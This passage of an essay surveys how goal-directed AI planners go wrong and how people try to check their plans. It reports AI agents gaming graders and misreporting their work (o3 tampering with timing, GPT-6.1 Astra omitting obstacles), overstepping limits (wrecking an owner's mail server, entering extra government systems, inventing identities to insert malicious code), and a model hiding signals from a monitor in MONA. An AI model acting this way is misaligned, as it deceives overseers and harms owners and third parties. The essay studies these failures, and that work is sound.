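Even a system that could check P directly would do only what P specifies, and people leave out much of what they want. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome happens. In the example, your mother is inside a burning building and you can't reach her. The pump doesn't understand English, so you select her on its scanner and ask for the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building. The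 gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air, which satisfies the request because you didn't specify that she must survive.

If you forbid explosions, she might still fall from a window and break her neck. If you require that she survive, she might still be burned, and if you also forbid burns, the neighbours might still be harmed. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality. He accepts that a finite description of human morality exists but doubts that it is short.

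Whether an explosion is likely depends on how you word the wish, though. Suppose that without the pump your mother has a 40% chance of being rescued and a one in a million chance of being thrown clear by an explosion. If you ask only that she end up outside, a rescue is still 400,000 times as likely as an explosion. The danger comes from asking for the greatest possible distance, because an explosion would throw her much further than a firefighter would carry her.

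A planner that maximises Pr(P | do(a)) also chooses extreme actions, because it ignores how P would usually come about. If calling the fire brigade gets your mother outside 80% of the time and blowing up the gas main does so 99% of the time, the planner chooses to blow up the gas main.

Less dramatic side effects have the same cause. A STRIPS planner assumes that an action changes only what its description mentions. This assumption is one answer to the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes named in their 1969 paper. The problem is how to say what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything. No similar assumption protects things that the goal doesn't mention. If P is "this package is in London by noon", a plan that leaves every other package at the roadside still achieves P.

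Even "win this game of chess" is an incomplete goal if the planner can do more than move pieces. In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a reader imagines a planner that advises its user, who is playing a grandmaster, to ask him about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realises that the user knows about his affair and loses on purpose.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a real agent that did something similar. Somebody other than its owner had asked it to keep a secret. It could have asked that person to change a password, but instead it wrecked its own mail server. The paper attributes this to a lack of common sense, since the agent seems not to have realised that its owner would lose access to email too. This was partly a failure of prediction, but a better prediction would have helped only if the agent had also given some weight to keeping its owner's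 email working.

### Searching for errors

Even if a score covers most of what people care about and is only sometimes slightly wrong, a search for high-scoring plans tends to find the ones that the score rates too highly.

Suppose 1,000 plans are all equally good, and each score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score will be about 3.2 too high, and with a million plans it will be about 4.9 too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

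If the plans differ in true quality, searching more of them still helps. Suppose their true quality varies as much as the errors do. The best-scoring plan out of 1,000 will then appear to be 4.6 standard deviations better than average but actually be 2.3 better. Out of a million, it will appear to be 6.9 better but actually be 3.4 better. The planner finds a better plan but overestimates it by more. This is a problem for the claim, which also requires the system to estimate its chance of success roughly correctly.

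Rare but large errors do more harm. Suppose the score is exactly right for almost every plan, but one plan in 10,000 exploits a gap in it, for example by marking the package as delivered without moving it. Such a plan always gets the top score but is really no better than average:

| Plans searched | Chance that the chosen plan exploits the gap | Average true quality of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
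| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | 0.0 |

(Quality is measured in standard deviations above the average plan.) Searching more plans helps at first but eventually removes all the benefit. A developer who tested this system with 1,000 plans would see good results nine times out of ten and might reasonably give it a faster computer to search more plans.

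This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

### Choosing something less than the best

If the highest score is suspicious, a system could settle for a good enough one, an approach the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Suppose the system in the table tests plans in random order and takes the first that scores at least 2. The chance that it chooses a plan that exploits the gap is only about 0.4%. Its choice will be about 2.4 better than average, which is only slightly worse than the best result in the table.

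But satisficing doesn't rule out bad plans, and its safety here depends on the random order. It also works less well when the standard is very high. If the system must be 99% sure of getting your mother out, blowing up the gas main may be the only plan that qualifies.

A quantiliser, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, starts from a source of plans that people trust, such as the plans people would come up with themselves. It ranks these by score and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. This makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it was in the source. If people would blow up the gas main one time in a million, the quantiliser will do it at most one time in 10,000, however wrong the score is.

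The same limit applies to brilliant plans. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, the quantiliser will choose that plan at most one time in ten million. Picking from a smaller top fraction would raise that chance but weaken the guarantee by the same factor. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. A system that picks from the top 1% at each of three steps could make a disastrous sequence up to a million times as likely as it would be if a human made the choices.

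Another proposal is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

```
score = Pr( P | do(a) ) − λ × impact(a)
```

Suppose your mother has a 40% chance of getting out if the system does nothing. Calling the fire brigade raises this to 80% and has an impact of 10, while blowing up the gas main raises it to 99% and has an impact of 1,000. The system calls the fire brigade if λ is between about 0.0002 and 0.04. If λ is lower, it blows up the gas main, and if λ is higher, it does nothing.

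The range is wide only because the impacts in the example differ so much, and somebody has to assign numbers to those impacts. They also have to choose a baseline to compare the world with. If the baseline is what would have happened had the system done nothing, then saving a life counts as an impact. A system could cure a patient to achieve its goal, then let her die of something else to bring the world back towards that baseline.

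### Leaving the goal uncertain

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that people should stop giving machines fixed goals. He proposed that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and treat their behaviour as evidence of it. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off.

Suppose a freight system has a plan that is worth 10 if it fits the owner's wishes and −10 if it doesn't, and the system estimates a 60% chance that it fits. Carrying out the plan without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average if the owner always knows whether the plan fits, because the owner stops it when it doesn't. Asking is still better if the owner gives the wrong answer less than 40% of the time.

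The advantage of asking disappears when the system becomes confident. If it is 99% sure that the plan fits and the owner is wrong 5% of the time, acting is worth 9.8 and asking only 9.4, even before counting the time the owner takes to reply. Acting without asking is fine if the 99% is justified. But a system that is confidently mistaken about its owner's wishes has the same reason not to ask, and the method doesn't guarantee that the system will start by considering the right possibilities.

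### Do language models make these examples obsolete?

Language models learn from human text much of what people take for granted. A chatbot asked how to get someone out of a burning building doesn't suggest blowing up the gas main. *Value is complex and fragile*, an introductory essay about AI risk, says that a mind unlike ours wouldn't know what *not* to do. To have it make a cake, we would have to rule out an endless list of things, such as squid and gamma radiation. As a prediction about language models, this was wrong, because they can explain how to make a cake without being given such a list.

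This helps with more than side effects. A model that learned from human text probably has some internal representation of "London" and "package", so its programmers may not need to build a translation by hand as de Blanc did. A user can also ask for what he wants in ordinary words instead of defining a distance on a scanner.

Yudkowsky responded to this kind of criticism in a note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024. He wrote that the essay had always been about how much information has to go into what an AI *wants*, not what an AI could understand or predict. This fits the original essay, in which he wrote that a safe genie has to share the values behind the wish. But if a system already understands those values, the remaining task is to get it to act on them, which may be much easier than writing them all down.

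AI companies now rely on models' understanding of what people intend. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the new version discusses at length how to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. Under the new version, a model should also check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, much as Russell recommended. Users can now also override the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects, which they couldn't do before.

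A document like this would have been useless to the Outcome Pump. Whether it is enough for a language model depends on whether the model acts on its understanding of the document.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task didn't want. METR reported several examples in 2025. In one, it asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster, and o3 wrote code that found the answer the scoring program had already calculated and interfered with how that program measured time. When METR asked models about such strategies, they disavowed them and showed that they knew users wouldn't want them, so the cause doesn't seem to be misunderstanding.

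A model's answer to a question doesn't prove that the model used the same knowledge while working. But it does show that a clearer explanation of the goal might not have helped much, because the model already had the information.

Training could produce this gap because it rewards what a grader, like the camera in the vault example, can detect. Suppose a model can't complete a task honestly. If it stops and says so, it scores 0. If it cheats, it scores 1 when the grader misses the cheating, which happens 80% of the time, and gets a penalty of c when the grader notices. Cheating then earns 0.8 − 0.2c on average, so training favours it if c is less than 4.

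Agents in 2026 still do this, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on METR's tests, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face to pass theirs. It has also happened outside tests of hacking skill. In June an OpenAI agent assigned to research government health spending got into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, which held only aggregated data. When the agent ran into obstacles, it gained access to three more government systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, which draws on a Live Science report.

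UA.News also reports that in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions that the researchers hadn't authorised. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer. The institute thought some of the tasks had been difficult or impossible to complete as intended.

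These cases are less clear than METR's. An agent might misjudge what it has permission to do, particularly in a test where its task is to break into things. Inventing identities to get code accepted is harder to explain as an honest mistake.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided in late September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch that October. The model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task gets hard. But according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it could carry on with a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in explaining what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier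 model.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within scope. The grader in the last example shows why. If it also wrongly flags 5% of honest, persistent work as a violation, honest persistence earns 0.95 − 0.05c on average, which is worse than giving up when the penalty c is greater than 19. A penalty between 4 and 19 discourages cheating without making the model give up on honest work. But if the grader caught only 10% of violations and wrongly flagged 10% of honest work, any penalty large enough to discourage cheating would also discourage honest persistence.

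Nobody has published evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra knew it was exceeding its permission in these tests. Its misleading reports suggest that it sometimes knew, but a model can also misreport its work by mistake.

The problem doesn't always get worse as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, says that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model released in October, was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to be honest about what had blocked it.

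These are mostly OpenAI's own results, and outside tests have been less reassuring. The AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This is compatible with OpenAI's results, because a model can behave better in ordinary coding and worse in a hacking test. OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes bad behaviour harder to detect.

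OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its system card, the safety report released with it. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its results may be a poorer guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

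The omitted obstacles matter because people often first notice that a goal is incomplete when they meet an obstacle. If a freight system finds that it can deliver a package by noon only by abandoning the others, its owner would probably prefer that the package arrive late, but he can say so only if the system tells him about the conflict.

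## Can a plan be checked before it is carried out?

An owner who sees a plan in advance can reject it, provided he can tell whether it will work and what else it will do. In a fully described problem, a validator such as VAL can tell him whether it will work. It goes through the plan one action at a time, checking preconditions and updating the facts. For the truck example, it does this:

| Step | Preconditions | State afterwards |
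|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to Leeds | truck in London | truck in Leeds, package in Leeds |
| 2. Load | truck in Leeds, package in Leeds | truck in Leeds, package in truck |
| 3. Drive to London | truck in Leeds | truck in London, package in truck |
| 4. Unload | truck in London, package in truck | truck in London, package in London |

The plan is valid because each action's preconditions are true when the action starts and the last state contains the goal. Without the first drive, the validator would stop at "load" because the truck would still be in London.

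The time needed to check a plan grows in proportion to the plan's length and doesn't depend on how anyone found it. So a simple program could confirm GPT-5's 1,729-step elevator plan, although nobody fully understands how GPT-5 works. But a very long plan, such as the one for the 60-switch puzzle, would still take far too long to check one step at a time.

### Branches and wrong models

Plans for real work usually have branches. Suppose a freight plan depends on 30 yes-or-no observations, such as whether a road is open or a driver has turned up. The plan might fit on a few pages, but it can unfold in 2³⁰, or about a billion, different ways. A computer that checked a million of these a second would finish in about 18 minutes, but with 60 observations it would need more than 36,000 years.

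Sometimes the validator can avoid most of this work. If the 60 observations concern 60 deliveries that share no trucks, drivers or money, it can check each delivery separately, which makes only 120 cases. It can also check randomly chosen courses. If 3,000 of them all succeed, we can be about 95% confident that the plan fails less than one time in 1,000. That may be good enough when the course depends on the weather, but it is much less reassuring when the course depends on a rival, who will look for one that fails.

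The validator's result also depends on the world model. If the model wrongly treats the main road as always open, the validator could approve a plan that fails when the road is closed. The validator also checks only the conditions stated in the goal, so it would approve the plan to fool the camera in the guarded vault if the goal were only to have the camera show the diamond.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

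*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of checking to advanced AI. The approach combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

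For the freight firm, the world model would cover roads, trucks and drivers. The specification might require that no driver works more than nine hours a day and that the chance of a chemical spill stays below one in a million. The AI that writes the plan could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the firm would use only plans that passed the check.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide. The world model could range from a neural network that nobody can inspect to a model that experts have fully audited or even derived from the laws of physics. Verification ranges from informal testing to a proof short enough for people to read. A strong method for one part doesn't make up for a weak one elsewhere, because even a perfect proof based on an inaccurate world model doesn't show that a plan is safe in the real world.

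They have a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan is safe for n steps, then:

```
Pr(the plan is safe in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)^n
```

Suppose a freight plan lasts 30 days and the world model has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong in any hour. The proof then guarantees only a 49% chance that the plan is safe. With a one in 100,000 chance of error per hour, it guarantees more than 99%. It also helps to stop after a day, compare the model with what has happened, and then verify the next day's plan, because each proof then has to cover only 24 hours.

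People are the hardest part to model. The world model can list everything a person might do, instead of predicting exactly what they will do, and the verifier then has to show that the plan is safe in every case. For example, the plan might have to work whether a driver arrives at 9:00, at noon or not at all. This avoids false confidence about people, but if the list is too broad, no useful plan will pass. No delivery schedule is safe, for instance, if the verifier has to allow for the driver steering into a crowd.

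### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to prove that certain bugs would not make the lander's software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even what would happen if a transistor broke. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, according to one analysis. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

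Checking a plan is harder still in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, among other applications, a system that screens DNA sequences and verifies that each one's risk of harm is below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting how a new virus would affect someone could require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and nobody could measure the starting state of them all. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

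The best reply is to try to prove something narrower. For example, a DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it can't make certain known pathogens, as a commenter on Dickson's essay points out. The proof would have to cover how the machine compares each order with a list, which doesn't require a model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues give other examples, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. But the synthesiser might still make a dangerous virus that isn't on the list.

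Dalrymple and colleagues also make a more ambitious argument. They worry most about AI systems that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and they argue that if such a system can exist, it must be possible to build an accurate enough world model. But an AI could know enough to carry out one harmful plan without anyone knowing enough to prove that a different plan is harmless, because the AI needs to find only one way to succeed, while a proof has to rule out every way the plan could cause harm. People might also be unable to read the AI's world model, although Richens and colleagues have shown that in some settings one can work out an agent's world model from its choices.

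It is also hard to know whether a proof applies to the machine in front of you. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. If you use an AI system over the internet, you can't easily confirm that it is the one the proof describes. Dickson concludes that physical systems would need continual inspection as well as a proof.

These objections are strongest for plans that depend on people or biology. Verification is much more practical for programs. For the translation of Bun, for example, the specification could be that the new program always does the same as the old one. Bun's tests covered only some of the possible inputs, but a proof would cover them all.

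### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is probably a £59 million British government programme, described in *Safeguarded AI* by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs it and funds risky research. David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, started the programme. Its original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verified what it did.

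ARIA had intended to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but in late 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs.

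ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for systems that control physical processes and made cybersecurity the main application. By late 2026 it was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Nora Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as director, writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme is due to end in 2027.

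Cybersecurity is a promising place to start. In an earlier American programme, attackers spent a long time trying to break into systems, including a helicopter, that ran some software verified by mathematical proof, and they failed to break the verified parts. Few other projects did the same because the proofs took so much expert work. AI could greatly reduce that work, and a proof is hard to fake because a small, trusted program can check it.

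If proofs were easy to produce, people would still have to check the specification and the assumptions behind it. Ammann treats this as a central problem and wants tools that find hidden assumptions and cases where a specification gives the wrong answer.

ARIA says it changed direction because of the speed of AI progress, not because it found the physical world too hard to model. Some of the physical work continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do, which is close to what our freight firm would need. But the programme has not yet demonstrated a verified planner running a real supply chain, and most of its new money is going into software.

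### Asking people to judge

Without a formal model, someone has to read the plan and decide whether it looks safe. Yudkowsky's example of a chess computer shows why this is hard. The computer's choice of a pawn move may depend on a tree of billions of positions, and reading just one billion of them at one a second would take about 32 years.

People can also reject good plans. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, AlphaGo made a move that top players at first took for a blunder and only later recognized as brilliant. If AlphaGo had needed their approval, they might well have rejected the move.

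A bad plan can also look fine. When language models analysed military crises in MA-Bench, they usually failed by leaving something out, so a reader would find few incorrect statements in their analyses.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested using a second AI to find the problems. One AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges which is right. In the chess example, the critic names the reply it thinks refutes the pawn move, the defender answers it, and they continue in turn, so the judge follows one line of play instead of every possible line.

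Debate can make a long plan much easier to check. Suppose an AI claims that a plan of about a million steps reaches the goal. The critic asks what the state will be halfway through. If the claim is false, at least one half of the plan must contain a mistake, so the critic picks that half and asks for the state at its midpoint. They repeat this until, after 20 rounds, only one step is left, and the judge can check it directly. The 60-switch plan would need 60 rounds. Irving and colleagues showed that, if both sides argue perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE this way, including whether a STRIPS problem has a plan.

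"AI Safety via Debate" reports a simple experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. The judge was right 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two AIs argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 89%.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with human judges. Two language models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges could see only the passages of the story that the models quoted. They chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question.

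Checking a plan is harder than either test. The story contained the answer, and the judges could trust the quotations, but a plan depends on events that haven't happened yet, such as next month's deliveries. The critic also has to know which half of a plan contains the mistake. If neither AI can find it, the judges may accept a bad plan. The AI with the better case won't necessarily be more convincing. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims changed people's minds about as well as accurate ones.

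### Approving one step at a time

Another approach is to train a system so that it has no reason to learn plans that people wouldn't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose doing this by changing what the system gets credit for:

```
ordinary training:  credit = reward now + rewards from later steps
MONA:               credit = reward now + overseer's approval of this step
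```

An overseer, who may be a person or another AI, approves a step if it seems useful for what comes next. This approval must not depend on the step's actual results. The system can still learn to take steps whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would help.

In one experiment, an agent in a simple game gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The game is meant to end after one box, but it ends only if a camera sees the box go in. An agent can therefore block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for an extra point. Ordinary training gives the blocking move credit for that extra point. Under MONA, the move gets none of that credit, and the overseer has no reason to approve of it.

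*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from data the original researchers released. The agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The agent trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

In a second experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the new version. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always matched the "correct" decision, while finances matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

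With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through its tone. When the applicant was a Welsh teacher, whom the data favoured, the summary described her finances positively. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary raised doubts about whether she could afford the loan. The monitor detected almost nothing. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to the model's decisions.

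So MONA can prevent a plan that an overseer would fail to detect, but only if the approval is independent of the result. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the approval depended on how well the copy did. The model went back to secretly signaling nationality through its tone.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge other limits of MONA. It doesn't stop a system from cheating in a single step, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program. The system still benefits from misleading its overseer about the current step. It also probably wouldn't learn a move like AlphaGo's, because the overseer wouldn't see why the move was good. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they think the risks are too small to justify the loss of performance.

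The overseer in the camera game also had unusually good foresight, because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already did the right thing. Heath replaced it with a program that had to learn what to approve. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training might have fixed this low success rate. Nobody has yet shown that an imperfect overseer could guide a system through work as complicated as running a warehouse.

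### Reading a plan inside the network

If a system plans before it acts, researchers might be able to find the plan inside it. The written reasoning of 2026 models often reveals their plans, but it can leave out important parts, so it is useful as a warning but doesn't prove that a plan is safe. Some researchers look instead at the calculations inside the neural network.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Its designers had not given it a world model or a search algorithm, and nobody knew whether it planned ahead or had just learned which moves tend to work.

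The researchers recorded the network's internal activity during 3,000 games. For each square on the board, they trained a very simple program, called a probe, to predict from that activity the direction from which the player would next enter the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. The network therefore held information about its future moves that was not obvious from the position.

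Together, the predictions for all the squares looked like routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw the network build these routes from both ends at once, and drop a short route when it turned out to be blocked. They also steered the network into making different moves by changing the internal activity that represented a plan. This is good evidence that the network was using the plans, because a probe alone could pick up information that has no effect on behaviour.

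Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) later studied a similar network and traced some of the mechanisms that do this. They found parts of the network that store a path in a particular direction and others that extend the path forwards or backwards.

Language models can plan in this sense too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. The model ended the line with "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" when they inserted that word, which shows that it was choosing the earlier words in the line to suit the ending.

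These plans are short, and the methods are far from complete. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Sokoban probes often missed part of a plan, such as one of the pushes needed to solve the puzzle. A similar gap in a freight plan would matter more than it does in a game, because the missing step could be a bribe.

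Sokoban also made the research easier. The network's internal layout matched the squares of the board, so the researchers knew where to look, and they could guess that the network would keep track of moves and pushes. Nobody knows what would correspond to squares, moves and pushes in a system that runs a freight firm. The researchers also trained the probes on what the network went on to do, which took only seconds to observe. If each plan lasted a month, collecting 3,000 examples one at a time would take 250 years, so researchers would have to run many copies or rely on shorter tasks and simulations.

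Even if they succeeded, the owner would know only the system's plan. He would still need a world model to predict what would happen if the system carried it out.
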